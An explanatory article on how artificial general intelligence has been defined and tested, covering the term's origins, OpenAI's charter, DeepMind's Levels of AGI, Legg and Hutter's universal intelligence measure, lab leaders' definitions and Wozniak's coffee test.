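# How artificial general intelligence is defined and tested, and whether any AI model qualifies

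## What is artificial general intelligence, and where did the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability. A single system could hold a conversation, check a tax return, learn a new card game and plan a holiday, as most adults can. Definitions differ on how broad and how good its abilities must be. Mark Gubrud coined the term in 1997 and Shane Legg did so independently in about 2001, but the ambition it describes is much older. For years the term was used mainly by a small and slightly disreputable research community. It now appears in company announcements, investment plans and lawsuits.

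### Generality and performance

Artificial general intelligence is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is capable only within one task or domain, however well it performs there. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the first book on the subject, Pennachin and Goertzel gave chess playing, medical diagnosis, driving and theorem proving as typical tasks for narrow AI. A later example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go but can't do anything else.

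Describing AlphaGo requires two scales, generality and performance. Generality is the range of different tasks a system can handle, and performance is how well it does each of them, usually compared with some group of people. A pocket calculator has superhuman performance because it multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive, but it has almost no generality because it can only do arithmetic.

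Early large language models had the reverse profile. They would attempt a poem, a translation or a recipe, but did most of these badly. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a vast set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The earliest LLMs had little training beyond the first stage. Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses the same pair of examples and calls the first LLMs "barely articulate" but general.

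Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that training a model on the single task of guessing the next word can produce broad abilities because text can be about anything. To predict it well, a model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. In people, brain damage can take away language but leave the ability to play chess and do mathematics intact. Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation between language and reasoning in an LLM.

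The best-known scheme built on the two scales is in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper better known by its subtitle, Levels of AGI. Its table, which the blog Zbigatron reproduces, puts calculator software at level 0, "Narrow Non-AI", so the calculator illustrates the difference between the scales but does not count as AI under this scheme. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where virtuoso means the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

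Musser describes the level of intelligence as a dimension independent of generality. Under the definitions of Morris and colleagues, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), the two are linked, because generality is the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". Raising the threshold shrinks that range. An early LLM is very general if any attempt counts, but hardly general at all if the result has to match a competent adult's. Two people who agree on everything a system does can therefore disagree about whether it is general if they set different thresholds.

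### The original aim, and the retreat from it

AI research began with the goal of general intelligence. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, conjectured that intelligence "can be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it" (quoted in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*). The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers for the field's first sixty years. He attributes the failure to get close to it to the difficulty of the problem rather than a lack of effort or brilliance (Brooks, 2018).

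Some early projects tried to build general intelligence directly. The General Problem Solver broke a goal into subgoals until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles that replace digits with letters, but it learned nothing from doing so. Cyc, which started in the mid-1980s, had people type common-sense knowledge into a computer in formal logic. This took an enormous amount of work, and Cyc gradually became more like a useful database with a specialized reasoning engine attached. Japan's Fifth Generation project also failed. Pennachin and Goertzel blame its lack of any underlying theory of mind, and complain that other researchers wrongly concluded from it that nobody should try to build an integrated general system.

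According to Wang (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction by a researcher who took part in the later revival, most of the field moved to domain-specific problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem of general intelligence was difficult. The narrow work succeeded, which made the general goal look worse by comparison. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to work on general intelligence in the 1990s, told Musser that if you talked about building thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

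### One term, coined twice

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and automated arms production would destabilize a standoff between equally matched powers. In his argument, AGI would replace the people who run factories and armies, who get tired or refuse orders.

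Gubrud defined artificial general intelligence as systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire and reason with general knowledge, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs human intelligence. *Nanotechnology and International Security* gives running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle as examples. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which hides what Gubrud wanted the definition for.

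AI researchers did not notice. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". In his August 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that this title seemed too controversial, since narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. Legg tells the same story in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). Peter Voss, another researcher involved with the book, told an Intel podcast that the three of them decided on the title together, though Legg could still have thought of the words.

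Accounts of the dates differ slightly. Burnell, Legg and colleagues date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". Goertzel also gives the book's year as 2005, but it came out in November 2006 with a 2007 copyright.

A conference series did as much as the book to spread the term. In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel describes meeting Bruce Klein, a futurist mainly interested in human immortality, and persuading him that AGI could solve the biology of life extension. Investors were not persuaded, so the two decided to raise the subject's profile first and held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Around 40 researchers came, by Wang's count. Goertzel realized there that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and a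 journal in 2009.

None of this produced an agreed definition. Legg had meant the phrase as a name for the study of systems that can do many things. "Advanced AI" did not fit, because it also describes AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is very narrow. Then people online began asking when AGI would arrive. They were using the term for a kind of machine, which needs a definition. Legg now says that leaving the term undefined was perhaps a mistake.

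The early texts also describe AGI differently. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote of a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Gubrud had required only that the system be able to do the work.

### Superintelligence, "strong AI" and consciousness

Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds the best humans across most domains. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), who described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. Legg says every definition of superintelligence he has tried has run into some significant problem. The distinction from AGI is clear enough in principle, since a machine that could do only what an ordinary office worker can do would meet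 several definitions of AGI but would not be superintelligent under any definition.

People often move from talking about AGI to talking about superintelligence, and there is an argument for linking the two. Gubrud thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it. A computer with human reasoning would not tire, would have direct access to databases and fast arithmetic, and could be copied without a 20-year education. Goertzel, too, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". If this argument is right, the stage between AGI and superintelligence might be short. They would still be separate stages, and evidence that a system has reached the first would not show that it has reached the second.

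"Strong AI" is an older rival term, which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. Goertzel objected to it partly because its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed a rude name for a program like Deep Blue, the chess computer. His other objection was that the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer running the right program really has a mind. Searle rejected that thesis, but it concerns what goes on inside a machine, so someone could agree with him and still expect a machine that does everything a person can do.

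Consciousness is separate from AGI for the same reason. Gubrud wrote that AGI systems "do not have to be 'conscious'", and Morris and colleagues made it a principle that a definition should focus on capabilities and leave out consciousness and sentience. The public often uses the term differently. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul. Wang complains that people treat "AGI" and "LLM" as the same thing and have never heard of other approaches to AGI.

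### How researchers test for it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Developers usually test an LLM on many of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists familiar examples, including GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It also reports a longstanding objection from the AI researcher François Chollet that a benchmark score measures skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. The crudest case is contamination, where the training text includes the test questions. Burnell and colleagues want private test sets for this reason.

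Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate systems. If one model gets 97% and another 98%, the gap may be due to a few badly worded questions. Researchers can then say that both models handle that kind of task, but they need a harder test to tell which is better.

Interpreting a score also requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would have the same instructions and tools as the AI. They would then report the percentage of those people the system outperforms. The choice of group can reverse the conclusion, because a system might score higher than most of that sample on contract law questions but lower than nearly every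 contract lawyer.

An LLM normally works inside a harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and how its context (the text it has in front of it) is managed. Testers can evaluate the model alone or the model and harness together. Burnell and colleagues favor testing them together, since companies often do not disclose the parts and testing the model alone tells users little about the product they will get. They concede that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. A comparison between two models can therefore partly reflect differences between their harnesses.

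The term "AGI" now matters outside research, and laboratories and investors have organized themselves around it. WIRED's *The Man Who Invented AGI* describes AGI as a focal point of deals among the largest AI companies, and Musser estimates that the term has steered trillions of dollars of investment. In his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk asked a court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI. The term also complicates forecasting. Legg has repeatedly found that people whose predicted dates for AGI are many years apart often mean different things by the word, and sometimes expect much the same future.

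## What do the main definitions require?

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. OpenAI's measures performance at paid work, Google DeepMind's measures how a system ranks among skilled adults, and an older mathematical definition measures the rewards an agent would collect across every environment a computer could simulate. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures a range of human cognitive abilities, while Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. The heads of AI laboratories often use the term to mean something else.

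### Paid work: the OpenAI charter

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company also promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This promise would typically apply once the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which nobody can judge without knowing what counts as AGI. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also used the term and raised the same problem.

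"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that writes excellent legal briefs but needs a lawyer to choose each step. The charter gives no measure of autonomy, such as hours of unsupervised work or how often a person has to step in. Autonomy can also depend on what a system is allowed to do. If a bank requires a person to approve each payment, it's unclear whether the system is less autonomous or the bank is just being careful.

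"Outperform" means doing better, so a machine that matches human work at a tenth of the price would fail unless cost counts as part of performance. The charter also doesn't specify which humans the machine must outperform. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to the level of their own scheme that starts at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but the charter's wording doesn't require that. The threshold is far lower if the comparison is with an ordinary worker in each job.

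"Most" presumably means more than half, but whether a system qualifies depends on what is counted. Suppose an economy contains 100 kinds of task and a system does 60 of them better than people. If those 60 take up only 30% of paid hours, the system meets the definition when we count tasks but not when we count hours. Counting wages could also change the result. So could counting whole jobs, since a system might handle most of the tasks in every job without being able to do any job from start to finish.

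"Economically valuable" leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. The work it covers also changes with the market. Offices once employed people to do arithmetic by hand, and stopped when machines could do it for almost nothing. If the definition covers whatever people still get paid for, each success by a machine removes some work from the list and changes what the definition requires. Fixing the list as of 2018 would avoid this, but the charter doesn't do so.

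The charter doesn't mention physical work either. Taken literally, the definition covers such work, because people pay for nursing, cooking and building. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI probably meant something narrower, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021. But that was three years after the charter's 2018 definition, and a company could close a division for many reasons. So it is still unclear whether a system would need to do physical work to qualify.

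Morris and colleagues like the definition's focus on what a system can do and think economic value is a possible measure. Their first worry is that the definition may miss parts of intelligence with no clear price, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence. They partly answer this by noting that creativity can produce books that sell and emotional intelligence can help someone run a company.

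They seem to think their other worry matters more for testing. A system creates economic value only when somebody uses it, and law or ethics may prevent its use even if it is good enough. But the charter's word "outperform" only requires a comparison, which researchers could run in a trial before any hospital or bank adopted the system. The trial would still need a fair sample of "most" work, which the charter doesn't supply.

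OpenAI's later descriptions are vaguer. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which no longer mentions autonomy or work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably disagree even about the year it arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the principles as a shift in focus from a future AGI toward present questions of power.

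### Ranks among skilled adults: the Levels of AGI

The Levels of AGI framework replaces a single threshold with a grid whose rows show performance and whose columns show generality. This version comes from the 2025 revision of Morris and colleagues' paper, and most of its examples date from 2023.

| Level | Cut-off | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
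|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks done by people |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; the best LLMs on some tasks | Not yet achieved |
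| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold; the chess program Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

Level 4 used to be called "Virtuoso".

Above Level 1, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system's overall rating is the level it reaches or exceeds on most tasks. One that outperforms 99% of programmers but does worse than the median skilled adult at most other tasks is still only an Emerging AGI.

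Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI" (Level 1). They judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They think the next level, Competent (Level 2), best fits most existing definitions of AGI, so a system rated "Emerging AGI" would fall short of what most people mean by the term.

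Morris and colleagues based their scheme on six principles. First, a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it. Second, it should cover both generality and performance. Third, the tasks should be cognitive, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical ability makes a system more general, but they don't require it. Fourth, a successful demonstration is enough, even if the system is never deployed. Fifth, tests should use tasks people value in real life. Sixth, a definition should describe the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint.

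Some of these principles conflict. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, though it sometimes draws hands with the wrong number of fingers. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, because most users struggle to write instructions that produce its best work. DALL-E 2 may therefore rate higher when judged on its potential than when tested under realistic conditions.

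Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 to 5. At level 1 the AI is a tool, like a grammar checker under a writer's full control. At level 2 it is a consultant that people call on for substantial help, at level 3 an equal collaborator, and at level 4 an expert that leads the work. At level 5 it is an agent that works on its own. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but their owners can still choose a lower level. A system that only answers questions could therefore count as AGI under the Levels, but not under the OpenAI charter.

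*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by contrast, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Including autonomy is reasonable in an essay about danger, since a system that acts alone poses risks that a passive one does not. For measuring ability, keeping autonomy separate seems better, because otherwise a system could stop counting as AGI merely because a user changed its permissions.

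The scheme's biggest gap is that it has no test. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks a test should include, what share of them a system must pass or whether some are compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They argue that choosing the tasks needs many disciplines and organizations, and that showing a system is not an AGI is easier because testers only have to find things people can typically do that the system can't. This doesn't help much with a system that passes nearly everything. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2026 that existing tests still didn't cover the full breadth of human cognition or robustly compare systems with people.

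Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, accept the two dimensions but propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the Levels treat generality as binary. A system that can do 40 kinds of task and one that can do 4,000 could both fall in the "general" column. Morris and colleagues' verbal definition of generality already allows for degrees, so the objection applies more to the grid than to the idea behind it.

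*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores AGI definitions against a set of criteria, rates the Levels highly for making generality explicit and for stating the role of autonomy. It marks them down because the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and no fixed procedure governs revisions. Renaming Level 4 did no harm, but moving its cut-off would change which systems qualify. The laboratory that wrote the scheme also builds systems that would be rated under it.

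OpenAI has its own five-tier scale, which includes a tier for AI that can do the "work of an organization". Fortune (2024) pointed out that Google DeepMind's list has no such tier. The two scales don't correspond, because DeepMind's ranks systems against percentiles of individual adults, which doesn't measure whether a system could run a company.

### Reward across all environments: universal intelligence

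Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for a person, a fly or a program. They went through definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and settled on a common core, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned it into an equation:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E**

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
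- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward from what has happened so far. Chess against a given opponent could be one. The rewards set the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
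- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short program can print a zero a trillion times. For a long random string, there is usually no program much shorter than the string itself.

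Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. On an intelligence test, 58 is wrong because test-takers are expected to find the simpler rule. An agent that prefers simple explanations will, on average, do well under these weights.

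Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others gets

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) + (1/8 × 0) = 0.5.

A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets

0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525.

The generalist scores slightly higher overall, even though it does worse in every game than the specialist does in its one game. If the specialist's game were the most complex of the three, the specialist would score only 0.125.

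Like that last specialist, Deep Blue scores low. Chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns little reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions paid off, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner could pick up simple patterns in almost any environment, though it would lose every game of chess.

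Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and the weights are even harder to calculate because each depends on the length of the shortest program for an environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. The mathematical definition of randomness can't be fully checked either. If mathematicians replaced it with a fixed list of tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. For a practical version, Legg and Hutter suggest sampling many environments and using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Veness worked on such a version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

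A working test still wouldn't show when a system becomes AGI, because the formula doesn't set a human-level score. Legg and Hutter intended Υ to rate each agent without comparing it to any group of people. They don't know what a person would score, but they suspect it might not be especially high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for information from human senses.

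The choice of reference computer can also change which agent ranks higher. In the toy case, a different computer could describe the third environment in 1 bit and the first in 3, which would swap their weights. If the generalist scored 0.55 everywhere instead of 0.6, it would get about 0.48 on either computer. The specialist would get 0.5 on the first computer and 0.125 on the second, so it would beat the generalist only on the first. Legg and Hutter admit this problem and say they have no elegant solution, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference computers.

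*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. I think there is good reason to be uneasy about that appeal. A hospital ward takes far more bits to describe than a coin-guessing game, so it would get a tiny weight, and the measure could rate an agent highly for skills that few people need. But equal weights across infinitely many environments don't give a usable sum, so some weighting is unavoidable and a critic has to propose a better one.

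Legg and Hutter later co-authored *From AGI to ASI* (2026) with Genewein, Franklin and colleagues. The paper treats machine intelligence as a continuum ending in a theoretical "Universal AI", and places superintelligence at the point where a system is more capable than large organizations of humans. That is stricter than Level 5 of the grid, which only requires outperforming every individual.

### What laboratory leaders mean now

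Legg now defines AGI less mathematically. In a 2025 interview with Hannah Fry, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he described a scale of AGI levels. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" can do everything human minds have achieved, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

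Minimal AGI is easier to reach than it may sound, because it doesn't require skills that most adults lack, such as translating Portuguese or auditing a company. The Competent level compares a system with people who have each skill, so it could require the system to match the median translator and the median auditor. Legg co-wrote the Levels, which treat Competent AGI as the best match for his earlier definition, but minimal AGI and Competent AGI differ on tasks that need training. His wording also doesn't specify which tasks count as typical, an ambiguity that Morris and colleagues had noticed in the earlier version. Minimal AGI has the advantage of matching the ordinary idea of a machine that can do what a person can.

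Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has a stricter definition. He requires consistent ability across all cognitive tasks, without the surprising weak spots of current systems, and the ability to invent. He asks whether a system could have invented Go, rather than just played it at championship level, or arrived at relativity from what Einstein knew. Many intelligent people would fail that test, but Hassabis could answer that he is comparing AI with what human minds have shown to be possible, which is close to Legg's full AGI.

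At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). In September, Google DeepMind launched an institute to study what comes after AGI and described AGI as close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Both statements can be true if the first is about ability and the second is about time, since someone who expects very fast progress can think a large gap in ability will close within a few years.

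Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term AGI. Business Insider reported in 2024 that he disliked its science-fiction connotations and the way some company leaders talked about a post-AGI world as if they were prophets. He prefers "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he again defined this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use everything a remote worker can, including a keyboard, video and the internet, and can carry out tasks lasting weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

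Amodei's definition also requires that the computers used to train the model be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A brilliant model that was too expensive to copy would therefore not qualify as "powerful AI", although it might easily be an AGI under the Levels.

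Amodei's definition is an awkward one for general intelligence because it depends partly on the number of available chips, which doesn't measure how clever a model is. But he is describing the level of AI that he thinks raises risks for civilization, so it is fair to count how many copies can run, since a million geniuses are more dangerous than one.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked at Meta and is now at AMI Labs, objects to the idea of general intelligence. On a podcast in December 2025 he called it "complete BS", arguing that people use it to mean human-level intelligence and that human intelligence only appears general. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and, according to The Decoder, accused him of a category error. In 2026 LeCun and researchers from Columbia, New York University and the startup Distyl argued in a paper that evolution specialized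 human intelligence and that we can't see our own blind spots. They proposed replacing the concept of AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*).

LeCun is probably right that human intelligence is limited in breadth. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that human competence reflects a narrow range of environments and cultures, and would not carry over to arbitrary problems. Legg and Hutter's doubts about how well a person would score also support this view. But it undermines the idea of AGI less than LeCun suggests, because one can accept that human breadth is limited and still ask whether a machine has it. His objection is strongest against people who treat "as general as a human" as if it meant "able to do anything".

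*The Relativity of AGI* also makes the more practical objection that "human" is not a fixed standard, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. The Levels partly address this by specifying skilled adults, although someone still has to decide who counts as skilled.

The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports LeCun's argument that someone shows real intelligence by solving a new problem without prior training, and that accumulated knowledge and learned skills don't show it. That would count against a system that knows almost everything but can't cope with anything unfamiliar.

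### One imaginary system under each definition

A hypothetical AI remote worker does the computer-based work of most professions better than 90% of the people trained for it, and it can work unsupervised for a day. It has no body. Every night it loses whatever it learned that day, and its harness keeps no notes. The answers below are my readings of how the definitions apply to this worker.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? | What decides it |
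|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Perhaps | Whether physical work counts, and whether "work" means day-long tasks or jobs that need months of memory |
| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | Probably | The phrase requires neither a body nor memory, but it is vague |
| Levels of AGI | Disputed | Its task scores suggest Expert AGI, but learning new skills is a requirement, and it forgets them overnight |
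| *Keep the Future Human* | Probably not | It is autonomous for a day, but the essay links memory to intelligence and physical ability to generality |
| Universal intelligence | No yes-or-no answer | It would lose reward wherever success depends on remembering earlier days, and the scale has no AGI threshold |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Probably not | Remembering what happened yesterday is something most people typically do |
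| Hassabis's usage | No | Total forgetting is a large weak spot, and it hasn't shown that it can invent |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | No | It falls short of a Nobel Prize winner and can't manage tasks lasting weeks; the missing body doesn't matter |
| LeCun's view | He rejects the category | He would ask how well it handles problems it has never seen |

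## What is the coffee test, and has a robot passed it?

To pass the coffee test, a robot must enter a home it has never seen, find what it needs and make a cup of coffee. No robot is known to have done so, and no team appears to have publicly attempted the full test. In 2025 and 2026, robots completed several parts of the task separately, such as moving around unfamiliar rooms or making coffee in a kitchen set up for them. The imaginary remote worker from the previous section, which does well under several definitions of AGI, would fail the test because it has no body.

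### Wozniak's remark and Hall's test

People usually credit the test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In 2007 the Brazilian technology magazine IDG Now asked him whether the age of intelligent machines was coming. He replied that it was coming very slowly and that each robot might master a single task, but "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (July 2007) quotes the interview at length. Wozniak was making a prediction, although the prediction-market site Manifold, which has a question on whether a robot will pass the test by the end of 2028, describes him as having proposed it as a benchmark.

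Wozniak's reason was that making coffee draws on 10 or 20 years of living. A robot would have to get around a house by sight, go the wrong way and turn back, find the kitchen and spot something that might be a coffee machine. He thought nobody could program all this, because people learn it by watching others. The blogger at Charcoal Design replied that a machine can do a very complex task without having learned it. Deep Blue, for example, played chess without learning it, because its programmers did the learning. The blogger also thought Wozniak had confused the years a child spends learning to walk with the seconds a visitor needs to find a kitchen.

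The remark became a test in October 2009, at a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, that Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organized to draw up a roadmap for AGI. The participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded narrow AI could not. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology and AI researcher, proposed "the Wozniak Test" and described it in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. He called it a *pons asinorum* for embodied AGI. The phrase, Latin for "bridge of asses", is the old name for an early theorem in Euclid that weak students couldn't get past, so Hall seems to have meant the test as a minimum requirement for AGI rather than proof of it.

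In the published version, a 2012 AI Magazine article titled *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues called the coffee test the equivalent of a Turing test for embodied AGI. They announced seven scenarios for assessing AGI but described only six under separate headings. Besides the coffee test, these were learning unfamiliar video games, attending preschool, working through a school reading curriculum, understanding stories and scenes, and joining a high school class as a virtual student. The preschool scenario had a robot version and a virtual one, which may explain the count of seven.

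Goertzel helped bring the idea to other researchers as an organizer of the workshop and one of the article's twelve authors. The short form on Manifold keeps the unfamiliar house, the kitchen, the ingredients and the coffee from Hall's version, but leaves out the householder and serving the coffee.

Wozniak did issue something like a challenge in March 2015, when Hall's test was already more than five years old. At a trade show in Chicago, he said someone should build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee, and he suggested it as a goal for a 15-year-old inventor. *What Does 'The Woz' Want?* (Weber, 2015) also reports that he now expected humanoid robots to become common in homes and factories soon, so he had evidently changed his mind about "never".

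### The protocol, step by step

Hall's version has about seven steps. Adams and colleagues kept his wording for most of it and added examples of what could go wrong.

1. **The door.** The robot starts outside a typical house or apartment and must find a bell or knocker, or simply knock. It should respond sensibly if it has the wrong door, if nobody is home or if the householder doesn't want it inside.
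2. **The explanation.** The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot has to explain itself and wait for an invitation to enter.
3. **The kitchen.** It must find the kitchen without bumping into people, walls, furniture or pets. If the householder points, the robot should go that way, and if she leads, it should follow.
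4. **The supplies.** It must locate the coffee and the equipment, perhaps with the help of a remark like "the coffee's in that cabinet over there".
5. **The brewing.** It must use whatever the household owns, which could mean pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup. Some equipment may be incomplete. A drip pot still works without its top, but a percolator doesn't.
6. **The taste.** The coffee must be how the householder likes it, so the robot probably has to ask.
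7. **The serving.** It must take the coffee to some other room.

The robot may ask questions throughout, and Hall thought some steps would require it to. Nobody may help it physically.

Hall didn't set a time limit, a number of homes or a rule about mistakes. A robot that took three hours, or broke a cup and succeeded with the next one, might pass or fail depending on the judge.

### Why Hall thought coffee was a test of generality

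Researchers had worked on vision, speech, planning and grasping as separate problems, each with its own setup and a clear definition of success. Hall's robot would have to combine all four without a separate setup or definition of success for each. According to the Foresight Institute post, "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them". If the coffee tin is empty, for example, the robot has to notice and decide whether to search another cupboard or ask.

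He also argued that programming the robot for every kitchen would be far too expensive. A team could give it a database of every coffee maker on the market, but would still have to program the movements for each one in every possible kitchen. If the team wanted only coffee, building a coffee maker into the robot would be cheaper. The only economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn, and such a robot could learn similar chores too. Adams and colleagues concluded from this that the test would be extremely difficult to game.

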